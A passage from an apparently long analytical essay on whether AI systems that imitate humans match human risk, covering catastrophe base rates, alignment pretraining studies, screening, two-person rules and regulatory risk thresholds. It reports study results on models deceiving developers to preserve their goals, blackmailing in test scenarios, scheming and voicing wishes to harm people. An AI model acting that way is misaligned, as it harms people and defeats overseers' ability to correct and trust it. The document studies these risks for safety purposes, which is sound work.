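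The list leaves out people who were willing to use nuclear weapons but didn't control any. In October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, Fidel Castro wrote to the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev urging a nuclear strike on the United States if it invaded Cuba. Khrushchev rejected the advice. Castro didn't control the missiles, so he isn't one of the 30, but an imitator of Castro in Khrushchev's office might have been very dangerous.

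### What people with great power have done

The human record is much worse for some other abuses of great power, such as genocide, than for nuclear war. In *No Lessons Learned from the Holocaust?* (2003), the political scientist Barbara Harff examined 126 internal wars and regime collapses that began between 1955 and 1997. Genocide or political mass murder began during 35 of them, or 28%. Other things being equal, autocratic regimes were about three and a half times as likely as democratic ones to start such killing.

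This comes closer to a rate given opportunity than most figures about political violence, because it includes the crises that did not lead to mass murder as well as those that did. The rate still depends heavily on the unit. About 130 countries existed in an average year of that period, so 35 cases amount to roughly one for every 160 years of government. Rulers are far more dangerous when their regimes are falling apart than in ordinary years, and an average over all years hides this. The figures also don't describe individuals, since mass murder takes many people, and a different ruler in the same crisis might have done the same.

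Even the worst rulers mostly killed people outside the group they claimed to serve. This supports the premise that few would accept extinction, but it also makes that premise a poor basis for calling imitators safe in general. Adolf Hitler was a partial exception. In March 1945, as Germany's armies collapsed, he ordered the destruction of the country's own infrastructure. Albert Speer, the armaments minister, worked to obstruct the order, and much of it was never carried out. The historical rate of disasters therefore partly reflects subordinates' refusals, which would not restrain an imitator that could carry out its own orders.

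People who reach great power are not a random sample. David Althaus and Tobias Baumann, in *Reducing Long-Term Risks from Malevolent Actors* (2020), argue that people with strongly narcissistic, psychopathic, manipulative or sadistic traits have caused some of history's greatest catastrophes. Their main examples are Hitler, Stalin and Mao. They think such people are often unusually driven to seek power, and that advanced technology could let one of them do permanent damage.

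A weakness of their historical evidence is that they started with the catastrophes and then looked for the traits. To get a rate, they would also have to assess rulers who had similar traits and did little harm. In a review of studies of ordinary leaders, *Shall We Serve the Dark Lords?*, Landay, Harms and Credé (2019) found only a weak positive correlation between psychopathic tendencies and becoming a leader. But a weak correlation in offices may be a poor guide to who wins a violent struggle for control of a state.

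Power may also change the people who hold it. In *Leader Corruption Depends on Power and Testosterone* (2015), Samuel Bendahan and colleagues let volunteers divide real money between themselves and their followers. They assigned the amount of power at random, so differences in character could not explain the results. Leaders with more followers and more options took more for themselves at the group's expense. The sums were small, and taking extra money is very far from mass murder. Still, if power makes people more likely to misuse it, a rate of misuse measured among people with a little power will underestimate the rate among people with a lot.

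### The few who would destroy everything

If one person is enough to cause a catastrophe, most people's restraint gives no protection. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines that physicists had discovered a way to make a nuclear explosion with common things such as metal, glass and an electric current. Nearly everybody would leave the method alone, but some among billions of people would destroy civilization even if they suffered greatly for it. Bostrom calls them the "apocalyptic residual". They have had little effect so far because the means have been hard to get.

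Suppose the residual is one person in a million. The expected number of disasters is then the number of people with the means to cause one, divided by a million. That is 0.00003 for 30 leaders chosen at random and 1,000 for a billion people. A residual this small could therefore never show up in a record of leaders.

The residual has some basis in real events. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult whose leader preached a coming apocalypse, tried to make anthrax and botulinum toxin before it released the nerve gas sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995, killing more than a dozen people. The cult had money and trained scientists, but its incompetence probably saved many lives. As with the pilots who deliberately crashed their planes, a handful of cases proves that the rate given opportunity is above zero. But there is no large group of people who had the means to end civilization and declined, as there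 is for crashing a plane.

In the discussion of the paper by Cohen and Hutter, the evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller raised a similar point, writing that some religious extremists and radical environmentalists want billions of people dead and that an imitator of such people could easily threaten extinction. Grilo replied that calling for human extinction is very different from being willing to cause it. Grilo also argued that training a leading model cost hundreds of millions of dollars in 2024, and that by the time terrorists can afford a model of that standard, everybody else will have better ones. Grilo thought the important factor was the share of the world's resources that terrorists control, and expected that share to keep falling.

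This reply works if defence takes about as many resources as attack. A police force with better models than a terrorist group can watch the group, block its purchases and develop vaccines. The reply fails in Bostrom's thought experiment, where one person can destroy a city with household materials and even a rich defender can't prevent it. Which case is closer to the truth depends on the technology, and the human record can't settle the question for weapons that don't yet exist.

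An imitator may also reproduce the residual by accident. If engineers train it on the behaviour of a whole population, an accurate copy acts like a member of the residual about as often as such people occur in the data, just as a copy of ordinary drivers sometimes drives as if drunk. If the residual is one in a million and a fleet performs ten million tasks a year, all with the means to end civilization at hand, the expected number of times it would use them is ten a year. If only one task in a million offered the means, the expected number would be 0.00001 a year. Engineers can greatly reduce the number of such opportunities even if they can't measure the residual.

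### Good intentions in unfamiliar situations

None of this requires malice. A learning system can fail under distributional shift, when it meets cases unlike those it learned from, and on adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to fool it. The cryptographer Wei Dai, in *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety*, sees no reason to expect human values to be free of the same problems. Evolution, upbringing and ordinary social life shaped those values, and people have tested them only in a narrow range of situations. An AI that did exactly what people asked might still give them so much power, so fast, that their moral judgement couldn't keep up.

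Dai calls weaknesses of this kind human safety problems. The wiki page *Human safety problem* quotes a description of a person as "a really badly designed AI with a convoluted architecture that nobody understands". It also pairs some familiar machine failures with human ones. For example, it lists drug addiction as the human equivalent of an AI finding a way to score well without doing its task.

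Suppose that a kind and careful courier had to decide which half of the world should receive a scarce vaccine first. Nothing in her life has prepared her for the choice, and her instincts might give an answer that she would regret after a year's thought. In an exchange about the idea, Dai gave a stranger example, a computer game that accidentally evolves creatures that seem sentient. Most people have no reliable intuition about whether it is all right to switch the game off, or whether it helps to save the state first if nobody ever intends to restart it. Always refusing to switch it off isn't safe either, because that could waste enormous resources.

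In the human baseline, these problems raise the chance of bad judgement given opportunity, even for people who would pass any test of character. They also make a clean record in ordinary work less informative, because the failures would appear only outside that work.

Other participants in the exchange replied that people don't rely on instinct alone, since they can also notice that a situation is unfamiliar, reason about it and ask others, and that this has worked tolerably well in cities, laboratories and other settings very unlike those humans evolved in. Dai agreed that intuition and reasoning can check each other. For example, a person whose political theory calls for killing a whole class of people may stop because the idea feels monstrous. But both can be wrong in the same way, and Dai suggested Nazism and cults as cases where somebody had found arguments that overcame both.

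The analogy with machine learning shows that such failures are possible, but not how common they are. Adversarial examples fool image classifiers with changes too small for a person to see, and nothing suggests that human values are that fragile. People also have time to correct themselves in most situations. The worry is strongest when someone must make a single irreversible decision quickly, and the human record contains the fewest cases of that kind.

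### Ordinary tasks and extraordinary powers

The best reply to all these worries is to keep the imitator in ordinary situations. A copy of the courier that only drives her usual rounds never has to allocate vaccines, and it has no more opportunity to end civilization than she has. P(O) therefore stays close to its human value, and the long record of ordinary behaviour applies again. This seems right for many useful jobs, and it is an advantage of imitation over methods that reward a system for finding new ways to gain influence.

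*Conditioning Predictive Models* gives another reason to think P(O) would stay low. It finds no reason to expect a system trained purely by imitation to become more capable than the people it copies, and treats this limit as a drawback of the method. For example, a copy of someone who can't design a new pathogen probably can't design one either.

A system can have superhuman powers even if each of its copies is only as able as a person. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) lists several ways this could happen. The system could use tools that search through far more options than a person can, as the Go program AlphaGo did with possible moves. It could draw on more knowledge than any individual has. Its copies could coordinate faster than a group of people, because computers can exchange information much faster than speech and writing allow. If the system had a motive to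 copy itself, the number of copies alone might give it superhuman ability.

If 10,000 copies of an office worker each ran 50 times as fast as the original, together they would do as much work as 500,000 ordinary office workers. Governments and armies employ that many people, but those people differ, and some will object, resign or talk to a journalist. Copies of one person would tend to make the same choice at the same time.

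Some proposals would give imitators such powers. The forum post *just imitate humans* suggests putting a group of people in a house with a computer, recording everything they type, and training a system to respond as the group would. Its author hoped that many fast copies might be able to stop anyone from building a dangerous AI, and thought this seemed fairly safe. One commenter objected that people are "reasonably benign" only while they have little power over others, and that the plan would train the system on people in that condition and then give the copies substantial power. Even if the people in the house were happy and cooperative throughout, their behaviour there would be weak evidence of how they would police the world, because none of them has ever had that kind of power.

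Confinement therefore has to cover what the copies can do together as well as what each one does. A company could limit the number of copies, their speed and the tools they may use, and keep people in the positions where a refusal matters. Letting the imitator ask its demonstrator for help, as Cohen and colleagues' imitator does, would not be enough, because the demonstrator would have no more experience than anyone else to guide her decisions in the most unfamiliar and dangerous situations.

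## Who the demonstrator is and how to choose a safer one

The theorems describe one demonstrator with one fixed policy, such as the courier, but a language model learns from many people. In pretraining, the first and longest stage, it learns to predict text by millions of authors, most of whom didn't know their writing would serve as a demonstration.

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, argue that a model learns in this stage to simulate the people, fictional characters and AI systems that appear in its training text. Later training refines one character, the Assistant, which users talk to. In one example, they wrote the opening of Claude Opus 4's reasoning, which mentioned hiding a secret goal, and the model continued by giving its goal as making paperclips. Stories about AI takeover often use that goal, and Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible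 that later training had encouraged it.

Fiction makes the human baseline harder to interpret, because a novelist who would never poison anyone may write about many poisoners. For an imitator of text, the baseline is how often people write that someone in a given situation does harm, which may be much higher than how often people in that situation actually do harm.

Some of the authors a model imitates are not people. *Conditioning Predictive Models* warns that an accurate predictor might infer that a malign AI probably wrote the text it was given, and continue as that AI would. Closer imitation would then make the output more dangerous.

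After pretraining, developers add examples of good answers. Paid annotators write some of these, and other models write more and more of them. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Beam's developers trained one teacher model for ability and another for safety, then trained the final model to match both. If a model copies a teacher with error e<sub>1</sub>, and the teacher copied people with error e<sub>2</sub>, the errors add up at worst:

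$$P_{\text{imitator}}(B) \le P_{\text{human}}(B) + e_1 + e_2.$$

Engineers can also treat the teacher as the demonstrator and measure its failure rate in a simulator instead of relying on a human record.

Today's leading models also undergo reinforcement learning, which is meant to change the behaviour they learned by imitation, so a bound on imitation alone doesn't cover them. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, rewarded a model for beneficial traits in realistic scenarios and saw improvements on dozens of benchmarks. Such training may well make a model safer than the people it first learned from, but to cover the result, the bound would need another term for how far reinforcement moved the model's behaviour.

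### One harmful author in ten thousand

Suppose that one demonstrator in 10,000 would do harm in one chance out of ten, and that the others never would. The pooled rate is

$$\frac{1}{10{,}000} \times \frac{1}{10} = 10^{-5}.$$

Almost every demonstrator is far safer than this figure, and one is 10,000 times as dangerous. A perfect imitator of the whole pool has the pooled rate on average, but it also uses the context to infer whom it is imitating. If the context is L times as likely to come from a harmful author as from a harmless one, and a share s of authors are harmful, the imitator's rate of harm is

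$$\frac{1}{10} \times \frac{sL}{sL + 1 - s}.$$

The table shows this rate for the original pool and for a pool from which a screen has removed 99% of the harmful authors.

| L | Rate of harm, original pool | Rate of harm after screening |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 20 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 20 |

The additive bound still holds here because it concerns an average over the contexts in which people were recorded. But a language model's users choose its contexts, and a malicious user can write one that strongly suggests the harmful author wrote it. Screening cuts the average risk a hundredfold but only halves the risk in the most suggestive context.

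The imitator's own actions are also part of the context, as with the copied drunk driver who keeps weaving. Here a single harmful act could only come from a harmful author, so the probability of harm at the next opportunity would jump to one in ten.

Real models seem to make inferences of this kind. Marks and colleagues discuss experiments in which models trained to write insecure code then expressed a wish to harm people in unrelated conversations. The same code did not have this effect when the user in the training prompts asked for insecure code. Marks and colleagues explain that writing insecure code unasked is evidence of a malicious character, whereas writing it on request is evidence only of obedience.

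### Choosing the text

The obvious way to get safer demonstrators is to leave out the bad ones. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested this by training 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch, varying only the training text about AI. One model was trained on ordinary web text. Another was trained on text from which a filter had removed most discussion of AI, about 9% of the documents. Two more were trained on the ordinary text plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems faced high-stakes choices. The AI systems behaved well in one model's synthetic documents and badly in the other's.

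Tice and colleagues then gave each model thousands of scenarios with two possible actions, one of them misaligned, such as deceiving its developers to preserve its own goals. The second column of results covers scenarios for which they had written no matching documents.

| Training text | Misaligned choices | Misaligned choices, no matching documents |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% |
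| With added bad behaviour | 51% | 40% |
| With added good behaviour | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones. The model trained on text about well-behaved AI chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model, after both were further trained to follow instructions and prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless. These were small models answering two-option questions, and none had gone through the reinforcement learning that leading models receive.

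Filtering can even make a model less safe. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) scored web text for safety and trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on different selections of it. They gave every model some safety training, then trained it further on harmless mathematics problems, which tends to weaken safety training, and measured how often harmful requests succeeded.

| Pretraining text | Successful harmful requests |
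|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 38.8% |
| Only the safest | 43.8% |
| Safest, plus harmful passages rewritten with explanations | 33.6% |
| The same, plus examples of refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, plus moral lessons | 20.0% |

Marking harmful passages with a warning tag during pretraining brought the rate down to about 8%, while adding the tags only in later training left it near 30%. Maini and colleagues suggest that the model trained only on the safest text did worst because it had never seen harmful material and had not learned how to respond to it. Similarly, a courier whose recorded rounds contain no dangerous junctions has not shown the system how to cross one.

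Filtering training data works better for removing dangerous knowledge than for preventing bad conduct. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that removing text related to biological threats left models ignorant of the subject in a way that was hard to undo by tampering, while other researchers' attempts to filter out toxic text had not brought similar protection. Removing this knowledge reduces a model's opportunity to cause a disaster, but it doesn't settle what the model would choose to do if it had the opportunity.

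The results on conduct may not carry over to larger models. In OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026), researchers trained a model about the size of o4-mini on 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' documents, then used reinforcement learning on mathematics and coding, without any safety training. The documents about good AI still helped on questions like those in the original study. On realistic tests in which the model acted as an agent, its results did not differ significantly whether it had been trained on documents about good AI, bad AI or neither.

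Anthropic had more success with its own documents. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained models on text about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow and on stories about admirable AI characters. This cut the rate of blackmail in a test scenario from 65% to 19%, and the benefit of the documents about principles lasted through reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness. The two companies used different documents and different later training, so their results don't directly conflict. But they show that we can't assume training on safer documents will make a model safer.

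Kutasov and colleagues also compared kinds of demonstration. Training on about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting temptation, in situations much like the test, reduced misaligned behaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the assistant in the examples also reasoned about its values, the rate fell to about 3%. A possible explanation, based on the mixture, is that many kinds of character, including a cautious schemer, might pass up one chance to cheat, but fewer would give honest reasons for doing so, so the reasons help to identify which character produced the example.

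### Screening people

Employers that handle dangerous materials select people for similar reasons. The US military's Personnel Reliability Program checks the medical history, conduct, and drug and alcohol use of staff before certifying them to work with nuclear weapons. Afterwards, supervisors and colleagues must report worrying changes, and commanders can immediately suspend someone from nuclear duties.

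Suppose a screen catches 90% of harmful people and wrongly rejects 5% of harmless ones. Applied to 10,000 people with one harmful person among them, it rejects about 500 harmless people and, nine times in ten, the harmful one. The pooled rate falls from 10<sup>-5</sup> to about 10<sup>-6</sup>. An employer may find 500 wrongful rejections hard to accept, but a company choosing whose recordings to copy loses little by discarding recordings of harmless people, so it can use a much stricter screen.

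Screening works only on what people reveal. The co-pilot who crashed the Germanwings flight had hidden his doctors' notes from the airline. A panel of behavioural experts later concluded that Bruce Ivins's history of mental illness would have disqualified him from a security clearance if the Army had known about it. Screening text has the same problem, because an author who would do harm only in some rare situation may have written thousands of pages that show no sign of it.

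### Two keys

A second safeguard, the two-person rule for nuclear weapons, doesn't require knowing who is dangerous. Nobody may be alone with a weapon or its critical controls, and each of the two people present must be able to recognize when the other does something wrong. In an American missile launch centre, two officers have to turn their switches together, and the switches are too far apart for one person to reach both.

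If each person fails with probability p and their failures are independent, both fail with probability p<sup>2</sup>. For p = 10<sup>-3</sup> that is one in a million. But suppose a share b of each person's failures has a common cause, such as a false instrument reading or a forged order that deceives both. Then

$$P(\text{both fail}) = bp + \big((1-b)p\big)^2.$$

With b = 0.1, the first term is 10<sup>-4</sup> and the second is less than 10<sup>-6</sup>. The pair is only ten times as safe as one person, rather than the thousand times it would be if their failures were independent. A third person would barely help, because the common causes would still make all three fail. Lowering b to 0.01, perhaps by giving the two people separate instruments, would make the pair about ten times safer.

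The rule also helps only with disasters that need both people to agree. If safety depends on an action, such as closing a valve, and either person can mistakenly block it, independent failures nearly double the risk, from p to about 2p.

The imitator benefits only if engineers record what the pair finally does. Copying one officer alone reproduces her risk of 10<sup>-3</sup>. Running two copies of that officer is little better if both get the same screen as input, because whatever causes one to err will probably cause the other to err too.

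Different models may share errors too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models err together more if they are individually accurate or come from the same developer. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) tested four pairs of models on difficult science questions. When at least one model in a pair was wrong, both gave the same wrong answer between 2.1% and 46.5% of the time, depending on the pair. If the two models in a pair err equally often, the second repeats at most 4% of the first one's errors in the pair with the least overlap, and at most 63% in the pair with the most. Exam questions are very different from disasters, but a company could measure shared errors this way when choosing its pair of models, instead of assuming the errors are independent.

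### Several runs of one policy

In 2016 Paul Christiano proposed reliability amplification, a way to combine several runs of a fallible policy into a policy that fails less often. He needed it for a larger plan, in which many runs of a weak system work together on a hard problem. If ten runs each have a 1% chance of going badly wrong, and any one of them can ruin the result, the joint effort fails almost 10% of the time.

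The simplest version treats each run as well-meaning with probability 1 − ε and hostile with probability ε. It has four steps:

1. Start three separate runs.
2. Let them discuss the problem, after which each proposes an action.
3. Each run votes for all the proposals it approves of.
4. Pick at random among the proposals with the most votes.

Two or more runs are hostile with probability of about 3ε<sup>2</sup>, or three in 10,000 when ε is 1%, and in those cases the method fails. Exactly one is hostile with probability of about 3ε. Let r be the chance that the hostile run's proposal wins in that case. The total risk is then roughly

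$$3\varepsilon r + 3\varepsilon^2.$$

If the well-meaning runs can't tell good proposals from bad ones, r is one-third and the method doesn't reduce the risk. If they can bring r down to one-tenth, the risk falls from 1% to about 0.3%, and engineers can apply the method again to the result.

Several things could prevent this. The well-meaning runs may not agree on an answer when there are many good ones. Long plans are worse, because choosing one run's first step may commit all the runs to a plan that only that run understands. A hostile run that is much cleverer than the others could persuade them. The formula also assumes that failures are random. If a question misleads each run 60% of the time, a majority of three is wrong about 65% of the time.

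Voting works very well when the task suits it. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used language models to solve the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between pegs, in a version that takes just over a million moves. They asked for one move at a time and kept sampling answers until one led every other by k votes. If a single answer is right with probability p and there is only one rival answer, the vote is right with probability

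$$\frac{p^k}{p^k + (1-p)^k}.$$

For p = 0.99, a lead of three votes leaves about one error in a million moves, so the whole solution would probably contain a mistake. A lead of four cuts the chance of any mistake to about 1%. Meyerson and colleagues also threw away answers that showed signs of confusion, partly because errors in such answers tend to be correlated. Their system made no errors. But every move in the puzzle has one correct answer, which each run could usually find. If p were 0.4 on some move, a lead of four would pick the wrong answer 84% of the time.

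People can also deliberate instead of voting, as in the proposal to record a group in a house. Time and discussion should catch many slips, but may do less for errors of judgement that members share. In *What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (2007), David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie had about 60 people from two Colorado cities discuss political questions in mostly like-minded groups. Members' views became more extreme and they agreed with each other more, which means that discussion raised b in the two-person rule.

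Christiano had doubts about an idealized group of this kind. In the 2021 discussion of the result michaelcohen presented, he thought the result might help to simulate HCH faithfully. HCH is an imaginary arrangement in which a person answers a question with help from copies of herself, who can consult further copies, and so on. He thought a faithful simulation would be noteworthy, but added that "HCH is probably not aligned". If he is right, even a perfect copy of the group would be unsafe. One possible reason is the group's size. If each consultation had a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful idea persuasive enough to spread to the final answer, a million consultations would have a 63% chance of producing at least one. Another possible reason is that the people would be working far outside the situations that shaped their values.

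### The safer behaviour has to be in the record

Once a company screens authors, rewrites text or pairs its couriers, the safe-demonstrator assumption becomes a claim about the group, or about the process that decides what the imitator sees, rather than about any one person. The company then has to estimate how often that process lets harmful behaviour through.

Deleting recordings of disasters is not enough to make an imitator safe, because most of the risky behavior that can cause them stays in the data. Suppose the courier glances at her phone at one junction in 100, and one glance in 1,000 ends in a collision. If engineers delete every recording of a collision, the share of junctions with a glance falls from 1% to 0.999%. The imitator learns to glance almost as often as before, and each glance is just as likely to end in a collision. The engineers would also have to remove the 999 in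 1,000 glances that did no damage, and supply recordings of a driver who keeps her eyes on the road.

Describing the better behaviour is a weak substitute for showing it. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about a fictional charter with seven rules for choosing ships' crews, then gave them demonstrations of only five of the rules. The models learned those five fully. For the other two, the documents raised compliance from 19% to 53% in one model and from 26% to 37% in another. These gains shrank when the researchers replaced the documents' own examples of the two rules with general descriptions.

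In another experiment, all 8,192 examples fitted both the charter and a policy of hiring the cheapest crew. A model that had read about the charter followed it 90% of the time when the two policies conflicted. After the researchers changed 164 of the examples (2%) to favour the cheaper crew against the charter, the model followed the charter only 13% of the time. It still endorsed the charter in conversation about as much as before.

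Those 164 examples were a small share of the data, but they were the only ones in which the two policies led to different choices. All of them showed the same preference, and the model copied it. A company that wants to know whether its data demonstrate safe behaviour should therefore count only the cases where acting safely means giving something up.

Ordinary work may contain very few such cases. If a courier must choose between a deadline and someone's life once in a million rounds, the company needs to record three million rounds for a 95% chance of capturing at least one such choice, and a single example may not be enough to learn from. The company can instead stage thousands of these choices in a simulator, with drivers selected for their care, but it would then be assuming that those drivers would choose the same way on a real street when they are late, tired and unobserved.

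## Whether matching human risk is safe enough for civilization

Suppose a company has chosen a good demonstrator, its imitator copies her without error, and the imitator's chance of causing a disaster is exactly hers. People who accept all of this can still disagree about whether the imitator is safe, because they disagree about how much risk is acceptable.

### Exchanging one risk for an equal one

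One argument for calling the imitator safe is that rejecting it protects nobody, because the courier keeps driving and hits someone on one round in a million, just as her copy would have. The company also gives up whatever the copy offered, such as cheaper deliveries. Insisting on a much safer machine can even lead to more deaths. Nidhi Kalra and David Groves argued in a 2017 RAND report that allowing driverless cars once they are slightly safer than the average driver would save more lives in the long run than waiting for nearly perfect ones.

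*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes a principle of this kind in European transport regulation. The principle, called "globalement au moins aussi bon" (French for "overall at least as good"), requires a new system to pose no more risk than the best existing ones.

The same argument applies to risks to civilization. Someone will have the authority to launch American nuclear weapons whatever happens with AI. If an exact copy of the president had that authority instead, with the same advisers and warning systems, the chance of nuclear war would be the same.

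All of this assumes that the copy takes a person's place. Suppose copies of the courier drive n rounds, people drive m fewer rounds as a result, and every round carries the same risk p. The expected number of disasters then changes by

$$(n - m)\,p.$$

If n equals m, the total risk stays the same. If nobody would have driven those rounds otherwise, m is zero and all of the risk is new. Copies are easy to make and many can act at once, so n could well be much larger than m.

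### Marginal risk

AI companies use similar reasoning in their safety frameworks, the documents that explain how they will handle dangerous models. The usual term is marginal risk, the difference in risk from some baseline. Ziosi and colleagues found that developers use very different baselines, including human performance, an earlier state of the world, their own previous models and competitors' models.

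In its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI gives its closest attention only to "net new" dangers, meaning that nobody could cause the same outcome without advanced AI, using existing tools such as those of 2021. A model counts as highly capable in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in making known threats beyond what the tools of 2021 offered. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet new legal requirements, keeps the comparison with 2021. When announcing it, OpenAI (2026) called the older framework the foundation of its approach.

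Another part of the 2025 framework uses competitors as the baseline. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. Under the framework, OpenAI must confirm that the rival's release has changed the situation, judge that relaxing its safeguards would not meaningfully add to the overall risk, announce the change, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) announced Google DeepMind's third framework, which also allows for marginal risk relative to competitors, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025).

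If the baseline moves with the market, risk can increase greatly even though every new model passes the test. For example, if each model is allowed to be 10% riskier than the last, risk can grow almost sevenfold over 20 releases. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that comparing new models with existing ones could make total risk grow exponentially. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, add that if companies count the risk they expect from rivals, each may behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

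A human baseline avoids this drift if engineers fix it to particular people at a particular time, but one isn't always available. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) estimates marginal risk by first working out the risk without language models. It notes that this method doesn't carry over neatly to scenarios in which people lose control of an AI, because those have no baseline. An imitator's conduct does have a human baseline, but only where people have held the same powers.

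OpenAI's 2026 framework also treats human level as a warning sign. A model reaches the second of its three tiers for loss of control when its impact is "broadly equivalent to an expert human" on complex, sustained tasks and it can reliably evade detection. This standard is based on capability, while the safe-demonstrator assumption is about how often a person does harm. A perfect copy of a trustworthy expert could therefore be as safe as the expert and still need the safeguards for a more dangerous tier, because nobody outside the company could easily tell it from an untrustworthy one.

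### Lower limits for larger disasters

Many people would reject human-level risk because we should tolerate less risk when the possible harm is greater. Guidance for airliner design already follows this principle. It allows a failure that significantly reduces safety margins about once in 100,000 flight hours, one that could kill a few of the people on board once in ten million, and one that would prevent the plane from flying on and landing safely once in a billion.

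The last figure, 10<sup>-9</sup> per hour, is the one that made aircraft software so hard to test. Regulators derived it from the historical record. Serious accidents had been happening about once in a million flight hours, and system failures had caused about a tenth of them. Regulators decided that new designs should have no more than one such accident in ten million hours, and they divided this allowance among an assumed 100 possible catastrophic failures. One of the strictest limits in engineering therefore began as a requirement to match the past record, which worked because that record was already good enough for the public to keep flying.

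The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, also started from existing risks but set a much stricter limit. Under its 1986 safety goals, an average person living near a nuclear plant should face a risk of sudden death from a reactor accident of at most 0.1% of their risk from all other accidents. At the time, that limit was about five in ten million a year. Koessler and colleagues explain that the NRC uses the goals to decide whether plants in general need new safety requirements.

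The table compares these limits with others that Koessler and colleagues collected.

| Field | Event | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| US airliners | A failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing | 10<sup>-9</sup> per flight hour |
| US nuclear plants | Sudden death of an average person nearby | About 5 × 10<sup>-7</sup> per year (a goal) |
| UK nuclear plants | Death of a member of the public | Unacceptable above 10<sup>-4</sup> per year, broadly acceptable below 10<sup>-6</sup> |
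| UK transport of dangerous substances | An accident that kills 1,000 people | Unacceptable at 10<sup>-4</sup> per year, acceptable at 10<sup>-6</sup> |
| Swiss fixed installations and tunnels | An accident that kills 1,000 people | Unacceptable at 10<sup>-9</sup> per year, acceptable at 10<sup>-11</sup> |

The British and Swiss limits for the same number of deaths differ by a factor of 100,000, so regulators plainly have no agreed way of choosing them. But they do agree on the direction. Many use a rule of the form

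$$F(N) = \frac{C}{N^a},$$

where F(N) is the highest tolerable frequency of accidents that kill N people, and C and a are constants. With a = 1, an accident ten times as deadly has to be ten times as rare. With a = 2, as in Dutch guidelines for sites that store hazardous substances, it has to be a hundred times as rare.

Nobody designed these rules for the end of civilization, but extending them that far shows how far apart the standards are. Under the more lenient British figure, a 10<sup>-4</sup> annual risk of 1,000 deaths is unacceptable. The equivalent for eight billion deaths is about 10<sup>-11</sup> a year with a = 1, and about 2 × 10<sup>-18</sup> with a = 2. Neither figure includes the people who would never be born. Toby Ord's estimate of one in six per century, or about 0.18% a year, is more than 100 million times the a = 1 figure.

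No track record could show that anything meets such a limit, since even the first limit would require 240 billion years without a disaster. The NRC's approach gives a less extreme target. If a regulator allowed AI to increase the existing risk of 0.18% a year by a thousandth, the limit would be about two in a million a year. That is still far too low for past cases or expert forecasts to establish, but engineers could work towards a case for meeting it with safeguards and staged tests.

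A strict limit does much more good when a machine adds risk than when it replaces a person. Suppose the person in a job has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster, and a regulator rejects a machine that imitates her because it misses a limit of one in a billion. She stays in the job, and the risk is still one in a million. The aviation limit makes sense partly because the risk of failures in an aircraft's systems comes on top of the risk of pilot error. For a machine that takes over the pilot's job, a regulator would also have to consider how often the pilot crashes.

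### Whether any AI rule sets a number

Koessler and colleagues want companies and regulators to set a limit on how likely a given harm may be, called a risk threshold, before they decide whether to release a model. Most companies instead use capability thresholds, which require safeguards once a model can do certain things, such as help a novice make a biological weapon. Because estimates of AI risk are so unreliable, Koessler and colleagues recommend using risk thresholds mainly to decide where to set capability thresholds. They think regulators are the most legitimate choice to set the risk thresholds.

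*CENTRY* (2026), a proposal for estimating and monitoring AI risk, defines risk as the expected harm over a set period and gives each component of a system its own limit within a risk budget. These limits can be tiny. If a regulator allowed all AI systems a combined one-in-a-million chance per year of ending civilization, and divided it equally among 50 systems, each system's limit would be two in 100 million per year. By the rule of three, showing that this limit was met from a track record alone would take 150 million system-years without a disaster.

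As of December 2026, no AI law in force and no published company commitment appears to set a maximum probability of catastrophe. Most of the published numbers define how severe a harm must be to count. OpenAI's 2026 framework, written partly to comply with California's law on frontier AI, covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. Its 2025 framework sets the bar much higher, at thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI says it will accept risks that remain "within acceptable levels" after safeguards, but gives no probability. The EU's AI Act calls for measures proportionate to the severity and probability of the risks from the most capable general-purpose models, but doesn't specify what probability is too high.

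Some companies have set numerical limits for test results. In August 2025, for example, xAI said it would keep its models from answering more than one in 20 restricted queries. Such a limit is easy to check, but no one can convert it into a probability of disaster without knowing who sends the queries and what they do with the answers.

Outside assessments suggest that companies have made little progress in setting clear risk limits. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) criticized companies' policies for lacking well-defined risk limits and quantitative risk estimates. Ten months later, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored every company below 25% on stating risk limits that outsiders could verify. If an imitator had a proven risk bound of, say, one in 100,000 a year, there would therefore be no official figure to compare it with.

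### How much safer people want machines to be

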